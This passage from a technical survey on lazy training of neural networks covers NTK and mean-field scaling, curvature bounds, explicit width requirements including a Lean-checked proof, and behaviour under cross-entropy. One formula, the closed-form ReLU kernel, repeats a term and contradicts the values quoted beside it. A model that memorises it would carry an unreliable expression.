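The bound on the gap is also loose if we compute it before training. For the square loss, the stability lemma bounds the gap by G/σ_min². With α = 10,000, this gives 0.005 for the three-output model, close to the true maximum of 0.003, but computing G requires running the training. If we instead estimate G in advance from the distance bound, the bound on the gap becomes 1.5, which is almost useless.

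Training inputs that lie close together make σ_min small. If two inputs are identical, so are their gradients, and σ_min is zero. Several papers bound the kernel's smallest eigenvalue from below in terms of the separation between inputs, including *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026). *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) lists a bound of order δ²/d³ for wide enough two-layer ReLU networks with d-dimensional inputs, where δ is the separation. Halving δ halves the guaranteed σ_min, which multiplies the required α by four in the last two rows of the table and by eight in the others.

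The bound of Boix-Adserà and Littwin for a fixed training time avoids σ_min altogether, and one can combine it with the exponential decay. Up to a time T, their theorem limits the gap to 3·T·Lip(Dh)·D²/α. After T, both runs are within D·exp(−σ_min²T/4) of the target, so the gap is at most twice that. Choosing T slightly longer than 1/σ_min², by a logarithmic factor, bounds the gap for all time by a constant times

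(Lip(Dh)·D²/(α·σ_min²)) · log(α·σ_min²/(Lip(Dh)·D)).

This estimate depends on σ_min^(−2), whereas the one made in advance from the stability lemma depends on σ_min^(−3). Apart from the logarithm, no better power is possible, because the single output a·w + w²/2 with target 1 has σ_min = a and a maximum gap of about 0.324/(α·a²).

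## Why do wide networks become lazy without an explicit scale factor?

The infinitely wide networks of Jacot and colleagues keep a constant kernel even without a large output scale α. Chizat and colleagues explained this laziness for networks with one hidden layer by estimating the inverse relative scale κ_h directly from the width.

### Three estimates

Take a model that sums over n neurons,

h(w) = α(n) · Σ φ(θ_i),

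where θ_i holds the weights of neuron i and φ(θ_i) is its contribution to the N outputs. In an ordinary two-layer network, θ_i consists of input weights a_i and an output weight b_i, and the contribution at an input x is b_i·σ(a_i·x), with σ the activation function. The prefactor α(n) depends only on the width. The initial θ_i are independent draws from one distribution, under which φ averages to zero, for instance because b_i is as likely to be negative as positive.

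κ_h depends on the sizes of three things at the start:

- The initial output. The contributions are independent and average to zero, so the cross terms cancel and E‖h(w0)‖² = n·α(n)²·E‖φ(θ)‖². The typical output is of size √n·α(n), even though the sum has n terms.
- The derivative. The tangent kernel Dh(w0)Dh(w0)ᵀ is a sum of n matrices, α(n)²·Dφ(θ_i)Dφ(θ_i)ᵀ. None of these has a negative eigenvalue, so they add up instead of cancelling, and ‖Dh(w0)‖² grows as n·α(n)².
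- The second derivative. The weights of a neuron appear only in its own term, so the matrix of second derivatives for any output falls into n separate blocks. Its norm is that of the largest block, at most α(n)·Lip(Dφ), however many blocks there are.

With ‖h(w0) − y*‖ ≤ ‖h(w0)‖ + ‖y*‖ and constants dropped, these give, for large n,

E[κ_h] ≲ (√n·α(n) + 1) · α(n) / (n·α(n)²) = n^(−1/2) + 1/(n·α(n)).

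The estimate assumes that Lip(Dφ) is finite. If both layers train and the output weights are Gaussian, the largest block belongs to the neuron with the largest output weight, which adds a factor of order √(log n).

The bound on κ_h is also roughly the distance that each neuron has to travel, with each term giving part of that distance. Gradient flow moves each neuron at a speed proportional to α(n), and the outputs approach their targets at a rate of order n·α(n)². A neuron therefore moves about α(n)/(n·α(n)²) = 1/(n·α(n)) before the outputs have changed by a fixed amount. Removing an initial output of size √n·α(n) requires a further movement of about n^(−1/2). The table gives rough sizes for n = 10,000.

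| Prefactor α(n) | Initial output | Time to fit | Movement of each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| n^(−1/2), NTK scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| n^(−3/4) | 0.1 | 100 | 0.11 |
| n^(−1), mean-field scaling | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.01 |

A network becomes lazy as it widens if its prefactor α(n) makes n·α(n) grow without limit. NTK scaling meets this condition. Mean-field scaling just fails it, because n·α(n) stays at 1. Each neuron then moves a distance of order 1, far enough for its derivative Dφ to change unless φ is linear. As n grows, the distribution of neurons approaches the solution of a partial differential equation, the mean-field limit, in which the neurons still move.

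Chizat and colleagues compared the prefactors 1/√n and 1/n, where n is the width, on a task with 100-dimensional inputs and targets generated by a three-neuron network. As the width grew, the test error became high with 1/√n but stayed fairly close to zero with 1/n.

The same threshold appears in deeper networks. Li, Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, study networks in which every hidden layer has width n and each layer has its own standard deviation for the initial weights. They multiply each standard deviation by √n and take the product over all layers, which for two layers is n·α(n). If the product grows as any positive power of the width, the training loss of wide enough networks falls exponentially to zero, and the relative change in every layer's weights tends to zero as the width grows, however the scale is distributed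 among the layers. The power is ½ for NTK scaling and 0 for mean-field scaling. The proof covers smooth activation functions that vanish at zero and does not treat the borderline case.

### NTK scaling as a hidden α

The bound for wide networks in the fixed-time setting treated NTK scaling as mean-field scaling with α = √n. A change of units for the weights shows that this is exact throughout training. Put v_i = θ_i/√n and define

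g(v) = (1/n) · Σ φ(√n·v_i).

The NTK network is then √n·g(v). In terms of v, gradient flow on R(h(w)) becomes gradient flow on R(√n·g(v)) slowed by a factor of n, which is the same as gradient flow on R(√n·g(v))/n. This last objective is F_α for the model g with α = √n, including the division by α² that earlier sections added by hand.

In these units the curvature of g does not depend on the width, because the factor 1/n cancels the two factors of √n from differentiating twice. The tangent kernel of g approaches a fixed limit. Widening the network therefore changes little except α.

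Lazy training with an explicit scale α requires a model whose initial output is near zero. Here, the random signs make the neurons' outputs mostly cancel, so g(v0) is of order 1/√n and √n·g(v0) stays bounded as the network widens. Pairing the neurons so that their initial outputs cancel makes g(v0) exactly zero.

Theorists still use the output scale to control how lazy a network is. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) divides the last layer's sum by γn, so 1/γ plays the role of α. A fixed γ keeps the mean-field behaviour at infinite width, and γ → 0 gives the lazy limit. The hidden layers keep their factor of 1/√n, because using the mean-field factor in every layer of a deep network makes signals or gradients vanish. Simon and colleagues describe how this idea developed into the Maximal Update Parameterization, a set of rules for scaling weights and learning rates with width so that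 features keep changing in networks of any depth. They say it is now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

### The kernel of a two-layer network

Under NTK scaling, the tangent kernel of a two-layer network for inputs x and x' is

K_n(x, x') = (1/n) · Σ [(x·x')·b_j²·σ'(a_j·x)·σ'(a_j·x') + σ(a_j·x)·σ(a_j·x')].

The first term comes from training the input weights and the second from training the output weights. Researchers knew the second term before 2018 as the kernel of a random feature model, which keeps the input weights at their random initial values and trains only the output weights.

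At the start, K_n is an average over n independent random neurons. By the law of large numbers it converges to its expected value K(x, x') as n grows. For ReLU neurons whose input weights have no preferred direction, the expectation has a closed form. If all weights are standard normal and both inputs have length 1, with an angle ω between them, it is

K(x, x') = [(π − ω)·cos ω + (π − ω)·cos ω + sin ω] / (2π).

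This is 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at 90 degrees and 0 for opposite inputs, which activate no neurons in common. Correcting an error on one example therefore changes the output most for inputs in similar directions.

At finite width, the kernel K_n varies with the random initialisation. For a single input of length 1, each neuron contributes a random amount with mean 1 and variance 3, so K_n(x, x) fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of √(3/n), which is 17% for 100 neurons and 1.7% for 10,000. This variation is separate from laziness, because the linearised model uses the network's own initial kernel. A network can therefore follow its linearisation closely even when that kernel differs noticeably from K. Replacing K_n with K adds a second error, which also shrinks as 1/√n.

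The mean-field network starts with the kernel K_n/n. Multiplying its learning rate by n gives back K_n, so the two scalings begin training with the same kernel. Their training then differs only because the neurons of the mean-field network move far enough to change the kernel.

In deeper networks, the kernel is no longer an average over independent neurons, because each layer's inputs come from the random layer below. Jacot and colleagues showed that the kernel still converges.

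### Scale or curvature?

For wide networks, Liu and colleagues reject the explanation of Chizat and colleagues that laziness comes from an implicit choice of scale. They split the inverse relative scale into two factors,

κ_h = ‖h(w0) − y*‖ × (‖D²h(w0)‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖²),

and point out that an explicit α leaves the second factor of h alone. It works by shrinking the first, since it amounts to shrinking the targets. In the networks of Jacot and colleagues, nobody shrinks the targets, and the initial output is of order 1 instead of zero. The first factor therefore stays of order 1, and κ_h can be small only if the second factor is.

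They show where the small second factor comes from in a network with fixed output weights v_i = ±1,

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ v_i·σ(w_i·x).

For a one-dimensional input x, the Hessian of f (its matrix of second derivatives) is diagonal, with entries v_i·σ''(w_i·x)·x²/√n. Its norm is the largest of these in absolute value, which is of order 1/√n. The squared length of the gradient is an average of n positive numbers and stays of order 1. The output's sensitivity to neuron i is v_i/√n. The Hessian's norm depends on the largest of these sensitivities, while the gradient's length depends on the length of the whole vector of them, which is of order 1.

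For deeper networks the Hessian is not diagonal, but the same two norms control the two quantities. Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, everywhere within any fixed distance of the random initialization, where n is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with a linear output layer. Because it depends only on the model, it applies to any loss and training algorithm, provided the weights stay in that region.

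For the two-layer network the dispute is largely about bookkeeping. The network is √n·g, and one can count the factor √n as part of the model or as an output scale. The product κ_h is the same either way:

| | Distance to target | Curvature ÷ squared derivative | Product κ_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n counted as part of the model | order 1 | order 1/√n | order 1/√n |
| √n counted as the output scale α | order 1/√n | order 1 | order 1/√n |

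The change of units turns this network's original run into the rescaled one without altering the learned function at any time, so it doesn't matter that nobody shrinks the targets in practice. The objection is valid, however, when an arbitrary α is used as a model of width, because setting α = 1,000 in front of a given network changes what it learns and is not equivalent to widening it. Liu and colleagues remark that the two-layer calculation of Chizat and colleagues is not based on rescaling the model.

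The distance the weights move also depends on units. It is of order 1 under NTK scaling, but many practitioners instead put no factor in front of the sum and draw the weights with standard deviation 1/√n. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues show that in these units the kernel grows as n, the Hessian grows as √n, and the total movement shrinks as 1/√n. The Hessian is still smaller than the kernel by a factor of √n, so the network is as close to linear as under NTK scaling.

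The curvature account also explains why width supplies a scale. The √n appears because the output sums many neurons, each of which contributes a small share and has its own weights. *Fit without fear* (2021) stresses that size alone does not make a system nearly linear.

### Wide networks whose kernel changes

Suppose we apply a non-linear function ψ to the output of a wide network f. The diagonal kernel entry of ψ(f) at an input x is ψ'(f(x))² times that of f. Training has to move f(x) from its initial value to the one that fits the target, and ψ' generally differs between these two values, however wide the network is. With a sigmoid, which maps f to a value between 0 and 1, moving an output from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the diagonal kernel entry by a factor of 7.7. The Hessian of ψ(f) also contains the term ψ''(f)·∇f∇fᵀ, which stays of order 1 at any width.

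The number κ_h correctly reflects this. The new term makes the curvature factor of order |ψ''|/ψ'², which contains no power of n. An explicit α in front of ψ(f) − ψ(f(w0)) would still make training lazy, although width alone does not in this case.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 60 one-dimensional inputs from three classes, with network widths from 30 to a million. In one comparison, they used the same weights from the same run to compute two kernels, one for the network's three outputs and one for the probabilities that a final softmax makes from them. The kernel for the outputs changed less during training as the network widened, but the kernel for the probabilities changed substantially at every width.

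One can also treat ψ as part of the loss, because training ψ(f) under a loss R is the same as training f under the loss R(ψ(·)). The results for a fixed training time require this combined loss to have a Lipschitz gradient, but not to be convex. A wide f then follows its linearisation, and the final outputs follow ψ applied to that linearisation. So with a non-linear output layer, the kernel of the final outputs is not constant, but f is still lazy over a fixed time.

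A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network can have a similar effect. Each neuron there behaves like an output of the layers below. Its value changes by an amount of order 1 during training, and the layers above apply a non-linear function to it. Liu and colleagues prove for one such network, with quadratic activations on either side of the narrow layer, that the Hessian does not vanish as the other layers widen. In experiments with other layers 10,000 neurons wide, they varied the narrow layer's width from 3 to 1,000, and the relative change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of that width. However, the later paper *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (2022) finds that narrow layers do not necessarily destroy near-linearity, whereas a non-linear function on the output does.

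### Neurons with unequal shares

If laziness requires every neuron to have a small share of the output, unequal shares should prevent it. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, replace the common factor 1/√n by √p_j for neuron j, where

p_j = γ/n + (1 − γ)·q_j.

The shares q_j are fixed, decrease with j, and sum to 1. Setting γ = 1 gives NTK scaling, while for γ < 1 the first few neurons keep a fixed share no matter how wide the network is. Training changes only the input weights.

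The same curvature argument applies here. The sensitivities now have length 1 and a largest entry of √p_1, and p_1 does not tend to zero as n grows. With γ = 0.5 and q_j proportional to 1/j², p_1 tends to about 0.30, so the strongest curvature stays at about 0.55, in units where NTK scaling with 10,000 neurons gives 0.01. The bound on how much the kernel changes depends on the sum of the p_j², which is 1/n for NTK scaling. In the example the sum tends to 0.1, so a network with a million neurons has about the same sum as one with ten equal neurons.

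The kernel of such a network is random even at infinite width, because the few large neurons do not average out. Caron and colleagues prove that the features change at infinite width if and only if γ < 1. Their upper bounds on the movement of weights and kernel vanish only for γ = 1, but without matching lower bounds this does not prove that the features change when γ < 1. For non-linear activations, they therefore show that the first gradient step already changes the features by a non-vanishing amount.

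Training still succeeds for any γ > 0 if the network is wide enough. The proof splits the kernel into two parts. The part that comes from γ/n stays nearly constant and keeps the kernel's smallest eigenvalue away from zero, so the other part can change. In an experiment with 2,000 neurons and 100 examples, training was fastest at γ = 1, where the kernel hardly changed, and the kernel changed more at smaller values of γ.

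Under mean-field scaling, the network also learns features and all its neurons move, but each neuron's contribution vanishes as the width grows. With unequal shares, some neurons keep a noticeable contribution, which makes it easier to delete the others after training.

### Do the hidden activations stay fixed?

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the usual claim that hidden activations are static in the lazy regime. They agree that the change in each activation vanishes with width but argue that the change in the whole layer does not. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of the text8 corpus and compared the last hidden layer before and after:

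| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole change | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| Largest change in one activation | 0.096 | 0.138 |

They also prove that the inner product between the hidden activations for two inputs changes during training with probability 1.

The standard theory predicts that the vector of n activations changes by a fixed length, regardless of n. If 10,000 activations each change by 0.01, the change has length 1. But the vector has a length of order √n, here about 100, so the representation has changed by only 1%. The inner product of two such vectors grows in proportion to n, while a change of fixed length can alter it by at most an amount of order √n, so its relative change vanishes as n grows. For this reason, Caron and colleagues use a definition of feature learning that divides the change by the size of the activations,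 and by that definition the layer is still static in the infinite-width limit.

In these measurements, even the largest single change grew with width, whereas the theory predicts a fall. With only two widths, it is hard to tell whether this reflects the architecture or how far each network had trained. St-Arnaud and colleagues also say that their result applies when the last hidden layer has finite width and the widths of the other layers go to infinity, so it is limited evidence against a claim about infinite width in every layer. Their broader point, that many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output, agrees with Jacot and colleagues.

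### Width and depth together

The infinite-width limit assumes a fixed depth. If depth grows in proportion to width or faster, the kernel may not converge. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the ratio of depth to width is large, the kernel's random fluctuations exceed its average. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer may therefore count as wide at depth 3 but not at depth 1,000.

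Letting the width go to infinity first avoids these fluctuations but leads to another problem. For ReLU networks without biases and inputs of length 1, St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the kernel between any two different inputs, divided by its value for identical ones, tends to ¼ as the depth L grows, with an error of order 1/L. All pairs of different inputs then look equally similar. If the limiting kernel is used with zero initial output and training runs to convergence, the prediction at every new input is

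(y*_1 + … + y*_N) / (N + 3),

which is almost the average of the training targets and does not depend on the input. The network still fits its training examples exactly. It is perfectly lazy and has learned nothing that it can apply elsewhere.

One proposal is to limit the depth according to how close together the training inputs lie, and to stop training early. The closer two inputs are, the more layers it takes before the kernel loses the difference between them, so a larger training set, with closer neighbours, allows a deeper network. Early stopping limits the effect of the small eigenvalues that close neighbours produce.

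Residual networks offer another solution, because each layer only adds a correction to the signal. Multiplying the corrections by 1/√L keeps the signal stable as the number of layers L grows. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) combines this factor with the Maximal Update Parameterization and studies training as width and depth both go to infinity. Under this scaling, features can continue to change even at infinite depth.

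## How wide must a network be?

Width acts like an output scale of √n, so the error of the linear approximation shrinks as the width n grows. The theorems that establish this rarely include a number for how large n must be. One recent proof does, and it requires more than 10^15 neurons for 16 training examples. In experiments, however, networks with a few thousand neurons per layer already follow their linearisation closely.

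### A theorem for deep networks

Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 that wide networks of any fixed depth stay close to their linearisation at all times, even when training takes finite steps. Their theorem covers fully connected networks whose hidden layers all have width n, trained with the square loss. The activation function needs a bounded, Lipschitz derivative, which excludes ReLU. Write λ0 for the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on the training inputs, and λ_max for its largest. If λ0 is positive and the step size η is below

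2/(λ0 + λ_max),

then with probability as close to 1 as one likes, the gap between the network's prediction and the linearised model's at any input of length at most 1 never exceeds O(n^(−1/2)). The change in the kernel during training is also O(n^(−1/2)).

One step of gradient descent on the linearised model multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. When the step size η is below the threshold, no component of the error shrinks more slowly than the one belonging to λ0, so every step removes at least a fraction ηλ0 of the total error. The linearised model still converges for any step size below 2/λ_max, which is only slightly larger than the threshold when λ0 is small.

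The proof gives up two thirds of the fraction ηλ0. One third covers the random difference between the initial kernel and its infinite-width limit, and another covers the kernel's drift during training. Each step still removes at least ηλ0/3 of the error, so the steps shrink geometrically and the weights travel only a finite distance. The drift stays within its third if

n ≥ (18·K³·D/λ0²)²,

where D is the length of the initial error and K bounds both ‖Dh‖ and √n·Lip(Dh) near the starting weights. Dh has one row per training example, so K grows roughly as √N, and so does D. The required width is therefore of order N^4/λ0^4.

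Lee and colleagues do not compute K, so their theorem gives no usable width for a particular network. K also depends on depth. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, note that the rates in this literature leave out a dependence on depth, which is polynomial in some proofs and exponential in others. According to *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025), few rigorous results so far give explicit error bounds at finite width.

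### The kernel changes less than the theorem allows

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the weights and the kernel changed when they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 2^17 steps (about 131,000). The relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell as 1/√n. The relative change in the kernel was closer to 1/n, so a tenfold increase in width reduced it nearly tenfold, while the theorem guarantees only a factor of about three.

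Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, proved the faster rate for smooth activation functions. They showed that the kernel changes at a speed of at most order (1 + t)/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for training times up to nearly √n and requires any small group of training inputs to be linearly independent. Over a fixed training time, the total change is therefore at most of order 1/n, up to the same factors.

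A two-layer network shows where the extra factor comes from. Each neuron's weights move by an amount of order 1/√n, in a direction that depends on the sign of its output weight. The kernel is an average over the n neurons, so its initial velocity is an average of n terms of size 1/√n. If the output weights have random signs, these terms mostly cancel and their average is of order 1/n. Proofs that add up the absolute sizes of the terms miss this cancellation and give a bound of order 1/√n.

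The kernel's random variation at the start falls only as 1/√n. A wide network therefore differs from its infinite-width limit mainly because of its random initial weights, and much less because of training. Lee and colleagues saw this in a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 ReLU neurons, trained on 256 images. The linearised model tracked the network more accurately with the network's own initial kernel than with the infinite-width one.

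They found good agreement in more practical architectures too:

- A convolutional network with three hidden layers of 512 channels and tanh activations, trained on 128 images with momentum, stayed close to its linearisation.
- So did a wide residual network trained on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in batches of eight. Lee and colleagues had modified this architecture so that each layer had 1,024 channels.

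These results come from step sizes small enough for gradient flow to describe training well, and most of the experiments used few images. When Lee and colleagues increased the training set from 32 to 4,096 images, the error grew, although a wider network could compensate.

Depth also matters. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (*Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, November 2026) trained tanh networks of 2 to 32 layers on 2,048 images and measured how far the kernel rotates, meaning how much it changes apart from its overall size. The rotation generally grew with the ratio of depth to width in both convolutional and fully connected networks. In fully connected networks of 144 to 2,304 neurons per layer, the kernel stayed nearly constant when this ratio was small, unless the initial weights were also small.

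With small initial weights, the kernel varied little between random initialisations but rotated considerably during training, so low initial variation doesn't guarantee a stable kernel. In convolutional networks with 256 channels, the rotation grew tenfold with depth while the initial variation barely changed. In the convolutional networks that were shallowest relative to their width, the kernel changed by an amount comparable to its own size but hardly rotated. If a kernel only grows, training speeds up, so under the square loss the network's outputs match the linearised model's at the end of training but differ before then.

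### A proof with explicit widths

Zhu's proof, which Lean has checked from end to end, gives the constants that Lee and colleagues leave out. It covers gradient flow on a much simpler network, under these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer and NTK scaling. Training changes the input and output weights but not the biases.
- The activation function is bounded and has a bounded, Lipschitz derivative. Tanh and the sigmoid qualify, and ReLU does not.
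- The initialisation is paired, with output weights +1 and −1.
- The loss is the square loss, and the inputs have bounded length.
- The smallest eigenvalue λ0 of the infinite-width kernel is positive.
- The width exceeds explicit thresholds.

Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights, the gradient flow exists for all time, is unique, and satisfies

‖y(t) − y*‖² ≤ ‖y*‖² · exp(−λ0·t/2).

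This is a statement about convergence. It does not compare the network with its linearisation.

The assumption λ0 > 0 can fail. If all tanh neurons start with zero input weights and biases, the kernel consists of the inner products of the inputs, and it is singular whenever there are more examples than input dimensions. Gaussian input weights avoid this as long as no two inputs are parallel, but this claim has not been checked in Lean. Zhu instead estimated λ0 numerically for ten random sets of inputs at each of two sizes, and computed the width that the theorem requires for a 99% success probability. In each range of widths below, the lower end is the width for the median λ0 and the upper end is the width for the smallest λ0.

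| Training points | Input dimension | Estimated λ0 | Width for the initial kernel | Width for the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.048–0.066 | 1.8–2.7 × 10^8 | 2.5–5.4 × 10^15 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.054–0.086 | 3.9–9.0 × 10^8 | 1.0–5.5 × 10^16 |

A network has to meet both requirements, so fitting 16 numbers takes a network with more than 2 × 10^16 weights.

### Why controlling the drift costs so much

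A large enough width ensures that the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel is at least λ0/2. With paired neurons, this kernel is an average of n/2 independent random matrices whose norms grow with N. The average typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order N/√n, so keeping the difference below a fraction of λ0 takes a width of order N²/λ0², times a logarithmic factor.

The drift depends on how far the neurons travel. For tanh, inputs of length 1 and targets of size 1, Zhu's bounds combine as follows:

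- No neuron moves by more than 12N/(λ0√n). A smaller λ0 means slower fitting, which leaves the neurons more time to move.
- No entry of the kernel changes by more than 14 times that distance.
- The smallest eigenvalue of an N × N matrix can fall by up to N times the largest change in an entry.

The total has to stay below λ0/4, which gives √n > 672·N²/λ0², or

n > 450,000 · N^4/λ0^4.

For 16 points with λ0 = 0.048, N^4 is about 65,000 and 1/λ0^4 is about 190,000. The drift has an extra factor of N/λ0 compared with the initial kernel because of the distance the neurons travel, and the width has to grow with the square of that factor.

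One can do much better with the argument that gave the condition α > 4·Lip(Dh)·D/σ_min² for convergence at all times. If we count √n as part of the model, α is 1. Zhu also bounds the second derivative of each output in the Euclidean norm, and for tanh, inputs of length 1 and output weights no larger than 2, this bound is 4/√n. For N outputs together, Lip(Dh) is therefore at most 4√(N/n). With D = √N and σ_min² ≥ λ0/2, the condition becomes

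n > 1,024 · N²/λ0².

The required width is about 1.1 × 10^8 for 16 points and 3.6 × 10^8 for 32, using the smallest λ0 in each case. At these widths no output weight moves by more than 0.25, so the limit of 2 holds. The drift then requires less width than the initial kernel does. The total width falls from more than 10^15 neurons to a few hundred million because this calculation tracks the derivative Dh in the Euclidean norm instead of bounding the kernel entry by entry. The calculation is not part of the Lean proof, and it too guarantees only convergence.

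The requirement for the initial kernel is loose as well. The standard inequality assumes that every pair of neurons could contribute as much variation as the largest possible pair. Using the actual average, Zhu estimated that keeping the kernel's error below about λ0/2 for 16 points takes 0.6 to 1.4 million neurons instead of 33 to 61 million. The sharper inequality has been checked in Lean, but the widths are numerical estimates, and the main theorem still uses the standard version.

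In earlier proofs, the required network size depends heavily on the method. Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, cite a proof for deep networks that needs on the order of N^24 weights for N training examples, or 10^72 for 1,000 examples. They prove that about N^(3/2) weights are enough for a two-layer network with a smooth activation function and the square loss. For 1,000 examples, that is about 32,000 weights before constants and logarithms. Their result guarantees convergence without requiring the network to be lazy, and they use it to look for initialisations that may avoid the lazy regime.

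Even a condition that one can check numerically may fail at very large widths. Wenger and colleagues tested one that guarantees fast convergence for natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient to fit all output directions at similar speeds. The condition requires Dh to change by at most a sixth of σ_min anywhere within a distance 3D/σ_min of the start. They checked this on a two-layer ReLU network with 16 training points, using random weights at exactly that distance. The smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel rose sharply at a width of around 500, but the condition still failed at 10 million neurons. The theoretical bound on the change in Dh falls only as n^(−1/6) for this network, so halving the bound takes 64 times the width.

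The linear approximation may still hold at 10 million neurons, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A training run may stay much closer to its start than the random test points are, or move in directions in which Dh changes less. The data also made the condition hard to meet, because after normalisation all 16 inputs lay on a quarter of a circle, and inputs so close together make σ_min small.

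### The choice of norm

Zhu's attempt to prove that a network stays close to its linearisation ran into a difficulty that is often easy to miss in informal proofs. The bound on the Taylor error combines the size of the second derivative with the distance the weights have moved, and both depend on how one measures a change in the weights.

Suppose we measure the size of a parameter change by the largest change in any single neuron. In a tanh network whose input weights and biases are all zero, suppose we add 1 to every output weight and a unit vector in the direction of the input x to every input weight vector. No neuron changes by more than 1, so the whole change has size 1. But each neuron contributes 2‖x‖/√n to the second derivative in this direction, so the n neurons together contribute 2√n·‖x‖, which grows with width.

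In the Euclidean norm, the same change has length √(2n). Dividing the total by the square of this length gives ‖x‖/√n, which matches the rate Liu and colleagues proved. The parameters still move a distance of order 1 in this norm, so the Taylor error is O(1/√n).

| How one measures the change | Second derivative | Bound on the distance moved | Resulting bound on the Taylor error |
|---|---|---|---|
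| Largest change in a neuron | √n | order 1 | √n |
| Largest change in a neuron, with Zhu's bound on each neuron's movement | √n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Euclidean norm | 1/√n | order 1 | 1/√n |

Zhu shows that the argument in the top row does not work. It combines a distance bound that does not shrink with a second derivative that grows with width. The approximation may still be accurate, since a bound of order √n is compatible with a tiny error. The middle row suggests that even the largest-change norm works if one uses the fact, proved in the same paper, that each neuron moves only O(1/√n).

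An earlier Lean version of the argument had this problem. It assumed that the second derivative was at most a constant over √n in the largest-change norm, and derived an O(1/√n) error from that. Lean accepted the proof, but no constant independent of width can satisfy the assumption near typical weights. A proof assistant checks only that a theorem follows from its hypotheses, so someone still has to check that the hypotheses can hold.

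Lean has also verified the Euclidean version, but only under the assumptions that the training error decays exponentially, the gradient is bounded in terms of that error, and the output weights stay bounded. The convergence theorem gives facts of this kind, but Zhu states it for weights measured by the largest-change norm, and nobody has yet combined the two results in Lean. The calculation showing that the second derivative grows as √n has been done only on paper.

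Even after joining them, one would still have to bound the distance to the linearised model's own training run, for instance with the stability lemma of Chizat and colleagues, because the Euclidean bound concerns the Taylor expansion at the weights the network has reached. The constants would also remain large. For 16 points with λ0 = 0.048 and targets of size 1, the Euclidean bound guarantees a Taylor error of about 0.04 at 5.4 × 10^15 neurons.

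## Does the approximation survive cross-entropy training?

The guarantee for all time requires a loss with a finite minimiser, which cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, lacks. A classifier returns one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. With one-hot labels, which put probability 1 on the right class and 0 on all others, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the right class, summed over the training examples.

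With two classes, the network needs only one output, y. We flip its sign for examples of the second class, so that a larger y is always better. The probability of the right class is then 1/(1 + e^(−y)), and the loss is log(1 + e^(−y)), the logistic loss. This loss approaches zero as y grows but never reaches it, so gradient flow keeps pushing y up forever. The loss's curvature also falls, from 0.25 at y = 0 to about 0.000045 at y = 10, so no constant μ > 0 bounds it from below for all y, and the loss is not strongly convex.

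The theorem for a fixed training time needs neither property, so it still applies. The question is what happens when training continues.

### One weight under the logistic loss

Take the model h(w) = w + w²/2 again, with one weight starting at 0 and one training example. Its kernel is 1 + 2y/α, as before, and only the loss gradient has changed:

y' = (1 + 2y/α) / (1 + e^y)

ȳ' = 1 / (1 + e^ȳ)

The linearised equation integrates to ȳ + e^ȳ = 1 + t, so for large t the linearised output grows like log t. For the network, t equals the integral of (1 + e^u)/(1 + 2u/α) from 0 to y. The upper end of the range dominates this integral, which is therefore close to e^y/(1 + 2y/α). Taking logarithms gives y ≈ log t + log(1 + 2y/α), and the gap between the two outputs is approximately

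y − ȳ ≈ log(1 + 2·log t/α).

At α = 100 and t = 1,000, this formula gives 0.129, while solving the two equations exactly gives 0.114. The table shows the exact gaps.

| Training time t | α = 10 | α = 100 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.028 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.34 | 0.23 | 0.025 |
| e^(α/2) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The gap at any fixed time vanishes as α grows, in agreement with the fixed-time theorem. If α is fixed, the gap grows without limit over time, but extremely slowly. It reaches about log 2 at t = e^(α/2), when the kernel has roughly doubled. For α = 100 that time is 5 × 10^21, and doubling α squares it. The general argument for convex losses required α proportional to T² to keep the gap small up to time T. Here α proportional to log T is enough, because the loss gradient falls like 1/t.

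The predicted probabilities agree much better than the outputs do. On the training example, they differ by at most about 0.26/α, with the largest difference near t = 8. Both probabilities then approach 1.

On inputs other than the training input, the two runs can end up predicting opposite classes. We can extend the model to f(w, x) = xw + x²w²/2, with x = 1 as the training input. At x = −1 the linearised model's output is always −ȳ, so it keeps this input in the second class. The network's output there is α(w²/2 − w), which turns positive once w passes 2, moving the input to the first class. With α = 10 this happens at about t = 2.7 × 10^16, when the training loss is about 4 × 10^(−18).

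### Why the kernel cannot stay near its start

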